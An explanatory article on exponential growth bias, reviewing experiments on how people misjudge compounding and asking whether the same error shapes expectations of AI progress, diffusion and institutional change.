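# Exponential growth bias and the pace of social change in imagined AI futures

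## What are exponential growth bias and human-paced change?

Many descriptions of a future with very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) show science speeding up while society changes at its usual pace. A century of medical progress takes about ten years, but during those years parliaments sit for their usual terms, people follow the usual careers, and customs stay much the same. There are at least three possible explanations. The writer may have misunderstood compounding and pictured fast growth as a series of even steps. The writer may have judged, with good reason, that laboratories can speed up in ways that legislatures and families cannot. Or the writer may have chosen to keep society the same because readers follow a story about new medicine more easily when the rest of the world looks familiar.

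MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that advanced AI would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They expect slower gains in drug development, where experiments take time, than in mathematics or computer science.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as a "tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", which means treating compounding growth as if each period added the same amount. The bias varies in degree. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, describe people as partly neglecting compounding and class about a third of a representative US sample as fully biased.

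Sound judgement would be based on human-paced change, change whose speed depends on human lives and procedures, such as careers, elections, court cases and the succession of generations.

### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. If a jar starts with 100 coins and its owner adds ten a year, the savings grow linearly, to 100 + 10*t* coins after *t* years. If a bank account starts with 100 coins and earns 10% a year on the whole balance, including past interest, the savings grow exponentially, to 100 × 1.1^*t*.

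| Year | Add 10 a year | Grow 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,745 |
| 50 | 600 | 11,739 |

After one year the account and the jar hold the same amount, which helps to explain why people confuse the two kinds of growth. In the fiftieth year alone, the account gains 1,067, more than the jar gains in a century. A person who linearizes completely gives the figures in the middle column when asked what 100 becomes at 10% a year. That answer is 77% of the true figure after ten years, a modest error, but only 23% after thirty years and 5% after fifty, which makes it worthless as an estimate over a working life.

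But exponential growth can be slow. A sum that grows by 1% a year takes about 70 years to double. Linear growth in big steps can also stay ahead for a long time. Starting from 100, adding 50 a year beats 10% annual growth for the first 28 years. Exponential growth is sure to overtake linear growth eventually, but only if the percentage holds. In practice, the percentage often falls as growth nears a ceiling, and the curve bends into an S.

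### Doubling time

The most convenient way to describe exponential growth is by its doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. Write the yearly growth rate as *r*, so that 10% is 0.10. Each year multiplies the quantity by 1 + *r*, and *T* years multiply it by (1 + *r*)^*T*. The quantity has doubled when (1 + *r*)^*T* = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *T* ln(1 + *r*) = ln 2, and so

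*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*).

At 10% a year this is 0.693 / 0.0953, or 7.3 years.

When *r* is small, ln(1 + *r*) is very close to *r*, so the doubling time is about 0.693 / *r*, or 69.3 divided by the percentage rate. Rounding 69.3 up to 70 gives the familiar rule of 70. At 2% the rule is almost exact, giving 35 years. But ln(1 + *r*) is always smaller than *r*, and the gap widens as *r* rises, so the rule underestimates doubling times at high rates. At 30% a year it gives 2.3 years when the true figure is 2.6, and at 50% it gives 1.4 when the true figure is 1.7. At 100% it gives 0.7 years, although the true doubling time is exactly one year.

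Economists who write about AI use "explosive growth" to mean world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the modern rate. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, roughly the time a child takes to grow up and finish studying, while at 30% it doubles in less than three years, well within a five-year parliamentary term.

Some measures of AI grow faster still. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need to do it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the length of software tasks that the best models complete in about half of attempts doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the doubling time at roughly seven months. That is growth of about 230% a year, or multiplying by 3.3, for which the rule of 70 would wrongly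 give a doubling time of under four months. For growth this fast, it is better to state the doubling time directly than to use the rule.

### AGI, the AI transition, bottlenecks and diffusion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. In an accountant's office, such a system could prepare the returns, write to the tax authority to dispute its decisions, advise the clients and train the junior staff, though people would still have to do the physical work. Some writers use a different threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for instance, adopt a definition that requires AI to match at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

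People disagree about whether AGI already exists, partly because they use the word loosely. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's GPT-6 Astra model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that lead the research group Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result is some evidence against the claims, because a system that could do nearly all cognitive work ought to have passed.

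The AI transition is the period in which a society moves from little use of AGI to being reshaped by it. The transition to cars, for example, began when a street had one car and ended when shops had moved to where the parking was, people had taken jobs they could not walk to, and driving tests and insurance had become ordinary parts of growing up. The end of such a period is harder to date than the beginning. Two people who agree on every forecast about the technology can still disagree about whether the transition will last five years or fifty, because one counts until the machines are in use and the other until laws and habits have settled.

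A public notice period is an everyday example of human-paced change. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Better chemistry can't shorten that notice period, but changing the rule could. Some human-paced processes are slow only because people have decided that they should be, while people have much less choice about how long others, such as childhood, take.

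A bottleneck is a slow step or scarce input that limits a whole process, however fast the rest becomes. Clinical trials are the usual example in medicine. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI made the search instantaneous, the whole process would still take eight years, only a third less than before. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use the same example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they argue that finding the bottleneck is only the first step. The next is to ask whether trials themselves could become faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulation.

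Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first availability to wide and effective use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes how people took up dial-up internet in the 1990s. The price of a computer put them off at first, so they tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. They bought a computer some years later, when prices had fallen, and used the internet more as connections improved and websites multiplied. AI skips the early part of that delay, because a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users at once. Narayanan and Kapoor still insist that "deployment is not diffusion". Their best evidence is that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

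### Three clocks

These terms help separate three speeds that people often confuse when discussing AI: how fast AI's capability grows, how fast AI spreads through the economy, and how fast institutions and culture change. Institutions and culture here means laws, organisations, professions, family life and what people believe.

The separation draws heavily on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It distinguishes AI methods, AI applications and AI adoption, and argues that each moves on its own timescale, with transformative effects on the economy and society taking decades. Their later guide divides adoption further. Individual users learn and adjust slowly but fairly predictably. Structural, organisational and legal changes often need many parties to act together, and their timing is much less certain. New methods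 belong to the capability clock, products and their users to the economic clock, and structural changes to the institutional clock.

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Cotra had already run into this problem in March. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours, but the test had so few sufficiently hard tasks that the plausible range for the 12-hour figure was 5 to 66 hours.

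AI use is widespread but far from universal. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. For American businesses, the best series comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, shows the share rising from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question from producing goods or services to any business function, and the figure jumped, so the older and newer numbers are not comparable. On the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% by early October 2026. Use is much higher in large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, finds about 41% among firms with 250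 or more employees, compared with 21% to 24% among those with fewer than 50.

Two readings cannot show whether that growth is linear or exponential. The share rose by 7.3 percentage points in a little under eleven months, an increase of 42%. If it gains another 7.3 points in each period of that length, it will be about 32% after one period and 39% after two. Growth of 42% per period would instead bring it to about 35% and then 50%. A survey with ordinary sampling error might not distinguish between the two patterns for most of a year. The 42% rate cannot continue for long, because the share of firms cannot exceed 100%.

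Using AI also doesn't necessarily lead to economic change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms actively used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Light use may be part of the reason, since the executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected more effect over the next three years, but their average forecast was a productivity gain of only 1.4%.

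Institutions can delay change for generations, even when the delay is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor's example in the guide is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from not modernising has become clear. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI capabilities.

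MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this but draw a more worrying conclusion. If every historical process sped up tenfold together, the same events would just happen sooner. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, but everyone in it would think and talk ten times faster. They worry about technology speeding up while people do not. To illustrate this, they imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 taking its usual hundred years, but with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time. Slow institutions would then be dangerous, because decisions would keep coming due faster than anyone could think them through. An imagined future that shows this slowness as calm and ordinary may get the speeds right but leave out the strain caused by the mismatch.

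The institutional clock also differs from the other two in having no clear quantity to measure. The length of task that a model can complete and the share of firms using AI can both be measured, but a parliament or a marriage custom has no doubling time. Exponential growth bias is an error about quantities that compound, so a critic who finds it in a writer's slow-moving parliament has to show first that a compounding quantity drives the parliament's pace.

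## What have experiments found when people estimate exponential growth?

Psychologists and economists have measured exponential growth bias since the 1970s, mostly with two kinds of task. In an extrapolation task, people see a row of numbers or a curve and continue it, so they have to work out the growth rate themselves. In a stated-rate task, the experimenter gives them the rate, say 5% a year, and they only have to estimate the resulting amount. People's answers are usually too low in both tasks. But in an extrapolation task, people can also go wrong by misreading the data, even if they understand compounding.

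### The 1975 experiment and its problems

Researchers usually trace the subject to Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), in which people saw five successive values of a growing quantity, as numbers or as a graph, and were asked to continue the series by intuition. A typical series of this kind is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, where each number is about 2.7 times the one before. If those are the values for 1971 to 1975, the same growth leads to 22,026 in 1980.

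People's estimates were far too low. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), restate the model that summarised the answers. The series is *y* = e^(*bx*), where *x* counts the years and *b* sets the speed of growth, so each year multiplies the quantity by e^*b*. According to the model, people continue the series as if each year multiplied it by αe^(β*b*). Here β is the fraction of the exponent that they take into account, and α is a general readiness to give large answers, however fast the series grows. Both equal 1 for an accurate person. For most participants, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs.

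In the series above, *b* is 1, so the correct multiplier is e, or 2.72, each year. Someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 instead multiplies by e^0.2, or 1.22. Over five years, their estimate rises from 148 to about 400, less than 2% of the true figure. With the β for graphs, it reaches only about 180. Raising α to 1.1 increases the estimate for numbers to about 650. Repeating the last increase, from 55 to 148, five more times would give 613, so answers in this range look much like linear extrapolation.

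Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and notes that researchers cite it more and more (*On getting it right by being wrong*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). Hamann uses the case to remind readers that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics, and to warn against carrying errors forward for decades when a critical reading could have caught them.

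Other papers give separate reasons to distrust the fitted fractions, including one by Wagenaar himself. In the 1975 data, β was nearly the same for everyone, and people who did well differed from people who did badly almost entirely in α. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that rising series had been too hard. They compared the task to testing strength with a 1,000 kg weight, which can't show who is stronger because nobody can lift it. If they are right, a β of 0.20 is weak evidence of how well people perceive growth in an easier task.

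The model also wrongly predicts that people underestimate growth even after a single year, before any interest has earned interest. In *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, Levy and Tasoff found that three-quarters of their sample got the one-period answer exactly right.

Without the 1975 study, the general finding that people underestimate exponential growth would still stand, but the precise claim that they use a fifth of the exponent would not. Researchers have since found underestimation in new samples, using savings, economic growth and epidemics as the subject. Teichman and Zamir (2022), who reviewed the evidence for a law journal, call it "wide and robust". Wagenaar's follow-up experiments with Timmers are only partly independent of the 1975 study, since they had new participants and data but relied on the same model and similar series.

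### How the display changes the answer

The follow-up experiments show how much the size of the error depends on the display. Timmers and Wagenaar asked whether people would do better if the same growth were shown as a decline. Population growth, for instance, can be shown as people per square mile, which rises, or as square miles per person, which falls. Reversing the earlier series gives 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and the value five years later is 3. Most readers find a fall from 403 to 3 easier to believe than a rise from 148 to 22,026.

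Thirty-five students at Utrecht saw 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each, and were told to assume that nothing would stop the trend. One group predicted the value in 1980. Their median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the size of the starting numbers, and the best quarter of the group gave essentially correct answers. The other group did better still when predicting the year in which the series would reach a certain level, which was always 1980. Even the participant three-quarters of the way down the ranking was typically no more than two years out.

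This is probably because a falling series makes its largest changes first. By the time people have to predict anything, the series has already covered most of the distance to the final answer, and zero sets a lower limit on their guesses. A rising series still has nearly all of the distance to cover. A second experiment found a weaker version of the effect in graphs. Twenty-seven students compared pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the graph at the same moment, one steepest at the start and the other steepest at the end. In 67% of comparisons, they expected the curve that was steepest at the start to arrive first.

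The falling series also show that straight-line thinking can't fully explain people's errors. A straight line through 1,097 and 403 reaches zero within a year, so people who extended it would have predicted declines that were much too fast. The declines they predicted were generally too slow. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that people estimate a growth factor from the differences between successive numbers, and that small differences lead them to a factor too close to 1.

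If people judge growth from the gaps between numbers, as that account holds, then showing them more numbers over the same stretch should make their predictions worse, because the gaps shrink. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). A rival theory held that people fit a simple curve to the data, in which case more numbers should produce higher and better predictions. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden the climb from 3 to 148 as three, five or seven numbers, along with some steeper climbs, and asked them to continue each over an equal stretch.

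Seeing more numbers made people's predictions worse. For the series that rose from 3 to 148, the experimenters' fitted lines imply typical predictions of about 780 from three numbers, 440 from five and 320 from seven, when the right answer is about 8,100. Seeing fewer numbers seems to have given people a general sense that the answer would be large, without making them more sensitive to the growth itself. The fitted measure of that sensitivity, β, was close to zero in all three conditions, so people multiplied the last number by much the same amount whether the series was growing fast or very fast.

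Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, either by pointing to a position or by naming a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential trends when the points were noisy. Their accuracy on linear trends makes general carelessness or an inability to read graphs an unlikely explanation.

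On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The editorial *Highlights in psychology* (2023) summarises an experiment by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues that compared this kind of axis with an ordinary one. People made more mistakes describing what a graph showed when it had a logarithmic axis, but they misjudged where the growth was heading when it had an ordinary axis. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems.

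### How people compound a stated rate

Stated-rate tasks take away the work of detecting the growth. Levy and Tasoff designed their model for these, and it has a single number for accuracy. Write this as *a*, the interest rate as *i* and the number of periods as *T*. When the rate is constant, Levy and Tasoff's formula says that a person expects one dollar to become

(1 + *ai*)^*T* + (1 − *a*)*iT*.

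The person estimates growth as if a fraction *a* of the interest compounded, at the reduced rate *ai*, and the rest were set aside and earned nothing. When *a* is 1, the second term disappears and the person perceives the true growth, (1 + *i*)^*T*. When *a* is 0, the formula gives simple interest, 1 + *iT*. When *T* is 1, it gives 1 + *i* for any value of *a*, so the model avoids the mistake about single periods.

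Levy and Tasoff estimated *a* for each member of their US sample from ten questions about the value of financial assets. Participants earned money for accuracy and, because they took part online, could use calculators or ask friends. Even so, the median *a* was 0.6, and 96% of participants fell below 1. A third of the sample was fully biased, with an *a* of zero.

Under this formula, a moderate bias leads to large errors over time. Suppose a person with the median *a* of 0.6 estimates how 100 coins will grow at 10% a year. She expects 219 coins after ten years instead of the correct 259. After thirty years she expects 694 instead of 1,745, and after fifty she expects 2,042, about a sixth of the correct 11,739. She expects exponential growth, but at too low a rate, so her estimates fall further and further behind.

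The value of 0.6 has meaning only in this formula. Some later authors describe the model as a weighted average of the true exponential path and the linear one. In that version, a person with a weight of 0.6 would expect 1,207 coins after thirty years.

In the formula, the error also depends on the period used to state the growth rate. Growth of 10% a year equals growth of 159% a decade. At that rate, a person who ignores compounding completely expects 100 coins to become 400 after thirty years if she thinks in years, but 578 if she thinks in decades, because fewer periods leave less compounding to ignore. By the same reasoning, a lender who quotes a loan's weekly rate invites a larger mistake than one who quotes its yearly rate.

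Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between accuracy and either age or education. Showing people a graph of exponential growth had no effect. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, full accuracy was associated with 55–90% more accumulated assets than full bias. This correlation may arise because careful savers have had more practice with interest. Some mistakes came from addition rather than compounding. When people had to value an account with regular deposits, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the deposits.

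Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked about economic growth in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (2009). An economy that grows by 5% a year for 25 years ends up 238.64% larger, but multiplying 5 by 25 gives only 125%, about half the true increase. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast cite the study as part of their evidence that mathematical training and experience with growth don't eliminate the bias.

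### Growth rates and doubling times

A change of wording can improve people's estimates more than education can. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, report an experiment run on 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 in Switzerland. The 227 participants were mostly students in fields such as law, medicine and architecture. The experimenters excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, and asked everyone to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

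The students imagined a country where 974 people had caught a disease, and estimated the number of cases after 30 days. Half of them heard that cases were growing by 26% a day, and the other half heard that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate.

A student who treats the growth in the first version as linear adds 26% of 974, about 253, thirty times and gets roughly 8,600 cases. The correct answer is 974 × 1.26^30, or 999,253. The median answer was 15,000, which is much closer to the linear estimate and too low by a factor of 67. In the second version, the number of cases doubles ten times in thirty days, which multiplies the starting number by 1,024. The median answer in that group was 256,000, about a quarter of the correct number but 17 times the median in the other group.

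Both groups also answered a question about slower growth.

| Wording | Answer if growth were linear | Median answer | True answer | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a day | 3,600 | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 4,600 | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| Grows 26% a day | 8,600 | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 10,700 | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

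The second column, which is simple arithmetic, helps explain why the wording matters. Doubling times divide the month into fewer periods, so even a student who ignored compounding would do slightly better with them, but the linear answer rises only from 8,600 to 10,700. The rest of the improvement must come from students who actually doubled repeatedly. A student who rounds 974 up to 1,000 and doubles it eight times gets exactly 256,000, so some of the remaining error may come from losing count or stopping early. In the slower case, thirty days contain 3.75 doublings, and rounding up to four gives about 15,600, which may be why the median there was slightly too high.

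The students had more trouble with a third question, which asked how many infections the country would avoid if it cut growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 986,000, nearly all the cases, but most students guessed far too low with either wording. If they had simply subtracted one of their first two estimates from the other, any error would have come from those estimates. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele checked this for students who saw the third question first. They found that 66% of those who heard growth rates and 76% of those who heard doubling times gave an answer smaller than the difference between their own two estimates. So with either wording, people can underestimate the effect of a change in the growth rate by even more than they underestimate the growth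 itself.

### Warnings and smaller steps

Lammers and colleagues ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were rising very quickly. In the first, people recalled the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives misjudged the growth more than liberals did, which the researchers connect with President Trump's early statements playing down the virus. Because people were recalling news as well as judging growth, the study is a less direct test of compounding than a question with a stated rate.

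In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine linear growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than the other group's but were still too low. These participants also supported social distancing more strongly. Because the warning included the doubling time, the study can't show whether learning about the bias alone would have had these effects.

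The third study separated these better, because everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time. One group directly estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead, while the other first estimated the number after three, six, nine and twelve days. Working in steps raised the final estimates to 2.7 times those of the direct group. Again, the group with the higher estimates was more supportive of social distancing. The effects on support were statistically significant in both studies, but not strongly so (p = 0.019 and 0.024).

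This seems to contradict the older experiments, in which Wagenaar and Timmers report that going year by year had not helped people extend a series. Their two-stage account of the task, in which people first identify the rule behind the numbers and then apply it, can reconcile the results. In the older experiments, people had to find the rule themselves and settled on a multiplier that was too small. They applied it consistently, so five small steps gave the same answer as one large one. Lammers and colleagues supplied the rule and made each step exactly one doubling long. Their participants only had to apply the rule, and the steps stopped them from jumping to an answer.

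Lammers and colleagues suggest another reason why their instructions worked when earlier attempts to correct the bias had failed. The epidemic frightened people and filled the news, which may have made them more receptive to the explanation. The researchers cite older research from Israel during the high inflation of the early 1980s, when living with runaway prices seemed to make people more responsive to information about exponential growth. If the researchers are right, the same instructions might work less well on a subject people care less about.

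### Confidence and awareness

People who misjudge exponential growth rarely know how large their errors are. Research reviewed by Lammers and colleagues suggests that those who know least about exponential growth, and who apply linear reasoning most consistently, are especially confident in their forecasts. One explanation is that a consistent method feels reliable, because someone who always multiplies the rate by the number of years gets a definite answer every time and never runs into a contradiction.

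Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, tested whether people understand their own mistakes by offering to sell them help with arithmetic. People who understood them would pay most when the help improved their answers most, but participants' willingness to pay had hardly any relation to the benefit. The researchers conclude that people don't understand how much of their error comes from arithmetic and how much from the concept. This matters because a calculator can't correct a conceptual error, such as calculating 5 × 25 instead of compounding.

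Hearing about the bias doesn't remove it either. At the end of their experiment, Schonger and Sele showed the students the question about fast growth again and asked how most other participants had answered. Of the students who had heard growth rates, 83% said the others had guessed too low, but 90% had guessed too low themselves. Of those who had heard doubling times, 91% said the others had guessed too low, and 67% had done so themselves. Some may have thought of the problem only when the experimenters raised it, after they had given their own answers. Others may have known of the bias all along and assumed that it affected everyone else. Even a student who corrects for the bias has no obvious way to tell how large the correction should be. Tripling an answer of 15,000 seems like a large correction, but the result is still less than a twentieth of the correct number.

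### Trend damping

A low forecast isn't always a mistake about compounding. Harvey and Reimers (2013) suggested that trend damping, the tendency to predict that a trend will flatten out, can be a sensible adaptation because most real-world trends do flatten. The epidemic in Schonger and Sele's question, for example, would have to slow. At 26% a day, 974 cases would become nine million, roughly the population of Switzerland, in about 40 days, and would exceed the world's population a month later. Schonger and Sele note that most or all such processes have a limit, and that a logistic (S-shaped) curve may describe the long run better.

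People often can't tell from the early numbers where the limit is. Adding a ceiling *K* to the series from the 1975 experiment gives *y* = e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*/*K*), a logistic curve that starts out almost exactly like the exponential one.

| Ceiling | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 20 | 55 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 54 | 146 | 6,878 |
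| 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 52 | 129 | 957 |
| 410 | 3 | 7 | 19 | 48 | 109 | 403 |

If growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000, the first five numbers differ from the exponential ones by less than most real measurements could detect, but the value for 1980 is less than a third as large. A cautious person who saw only those five numbers could therefore reasonably guess well below 22,026. A guess of about 400, which the 1975 model implies for a typical participant, is harder to defend. A smooth S-curve that ended there would already have slowed visibly by 1975, to 109 instead of 148, so some sudden event would have to stop the growth.

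Experimenters have usually tried to rule such events out. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited", though people may not take that instruction seriously if they think it unrealistic. People still underestimated growth in Levy and Tasoff's financial questions, where this is less of a concern because the questions included the interest rates and a savings account has no natural ceiling.

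Two other results are hard to explain by damping alone. If people expected every trend to flatten, they should also have underestimated the linear trends in the scatterplot experiment, but Ciccione and colleagues found those predictions largely unbiased. Students also had the same reason to expect the imagined epidemic to slow down whether they heard "26% a day" or "doubles every three days", so the difference between medians of 15,000 and 256,000 has to come from the way they handled the numbers.

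Outside the laboratory, growth rates can change, so the two explanations can produce the same forecast. Suppose something stands at 100 and is growing by 10% a year, and two people predict that it will reach about 690 in thirty years. One expects the 10% to last but has the median bias in Levy and Tasoff's sample, which gives 694. The other compounds correctly but expects growth to drop to 5% after the first decade, which gives 688. The forecasts alone can't show who has made a mistake. To find out, one would have to ask each person what growth rate they expect in each year, then calculate the value those rates imply.

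## Do people make the same error about AI progress?

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks so. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), he compares public discussion of AI with the first weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though the growth in cases already pointed to one. He writes that people see AI make programming mistakes and conclude that it will never program as well as a human, or see little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress has stalled. Schrittwieser instead extended METR's trend in task length and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. On METR's measure, this happened early. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March, though with the wide uncertainty that Cotra described. The Foundation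 for American Innovation, in *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness".

One man's success in extending a trend doesn't explain why other people expected less progress. They may have failed to account for compounding, but they may also not have known how good AI already was, or may have had reasons to think the trend would end.

### Meikle's experiments

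The most direct test is Meikle's (2018) doctoral dissertation in business, *Unaware or Unaccepting*. Meikle set out to show that exponential growth bias leaves people unaware of how fast AI is improving. He also expected motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true, to make them reject the unwelcome consequences.

In Study 1, conducted in September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers or robots would manage each of twelve tasks, four of which machines had already done. The median guess for beating a professional poker player was 2020, although the program Libratus had beaten four professionals in a 20-day tournament earlier in 2017. The median for identifying types of cancer was 2030, though Meikle dates that achievement to 2016. Between 5% and 15% of people said machines would never do these tasks.

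These people underestimated AI as it stood in 2017, but the researchers gave them no growth rate and didn't ask them to calculate anything. Anyone who had missed the news about Libratus would have given too late a date, even if they understood compound interest well. Meikle also grants that people might have judged other tasks accurately.

In Study 2, he gave 388 people questions that AI experts had answered in earlier surveys. He expected them to give later dates than the experts had, but they gave earlier ones. The laypeople's median date for a 50% chance of machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person was 2040, and the experts' was 2045. For a computer that could pass as human in an hour of typed conversation, the laypeople's median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The comparison is loose because the experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, and the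 experts may have been the ones who were wrong. Still, the result counts against the idea that ordinary people always expect AI to arrive late.

Meikle also describes a pilot survey in which 100 people guessed when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Their median guess was 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had given him an estimate of 2025 or 2030 and considered himself more pessimistic than most experts. Meikle takes the gap as a sign that laypeople underestimate technology. In late 2026, self-driving cars cover a tiny share of American miles, so the laypeople's date looks more accurate than Russell's.

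Study 3 directly tested how people estimate compound growth. Each of 455 people imagined putting one dollar in a bank that paid one of six yearly interest rates, from 10% to 500%. They saw the balance for the first three years, then guessed, without calculating, what it would be after 20 and 40 years. The table gives the results for four of the rates.

| Yearly growth | True balance after 20 years | Median error | Error as share of true balance | Guessed too low, 20 years | Guessed too low, 40 years |
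|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | $3.73 | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| 25% | $86.74 | $66 | 76% | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | $3,285 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | $1,048,576 | $1.03 million | 98% | 92% | 95% |

Meikle measured errors in dollars, so they would grow with the true balance even if people were always wrong by the same proportion. The fourth column gives the error as a proportion of the true balance, which also rises until it nears 100%. At 10% interest, the median error is exactly the one a person makes by adding ten cents a year and arriving at $3.

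Computing power that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year. At that rate, most people in this study would have guessed far too low, but the question they answered was about a bank account. Meikle points out that people who think about technology can calculate growth instead of relying on intuition.

The remaining studies concern motivated reasoning. In Study 4, 802 people said how many times more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and chose a yearly rate of improvement for computers. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied after 50 years. Someone who put humans 1,000 times ahead and chose 50% learned that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. A second group answered the same questions about chimpanzees. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the result was 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group.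 Among people who had chosen a rate of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

So people were more reluctant to accept the result when computers overtook humans than when they overtook chimpanzees. The human group's average was still slightly above the middle of the scale, so "reject" is too strong a word. Choosing a rate for today also doesn't commit anyone to that rate for 50 years. Someone who expects computers to improve quickly and then level off near human ability has a good reason to think they are more likely to overtake chimpanzees than humans.

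The numbers are also hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale doesn't mean an absence of heat. Intelligence also lacks a true zero, so "600,000 times more intelligent" has no definite meaning, and a participant could reasonably hesitate over it.

In Study 5, 639 people rated their agreement with statements such as the prediction that computers and robots would be capable of most of today's human tasks by 2060. Average agreement was 4.16 when the statements contained only a prediction, 4.15 when they added a benefit, such as freedom for people to pursue their passions, and 3.66 when they added a harm, such as mass unemployment. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would a belief that capable machines will arrive and the economy will provide other work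 for people. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because participants gave a single rating to the whole statement.

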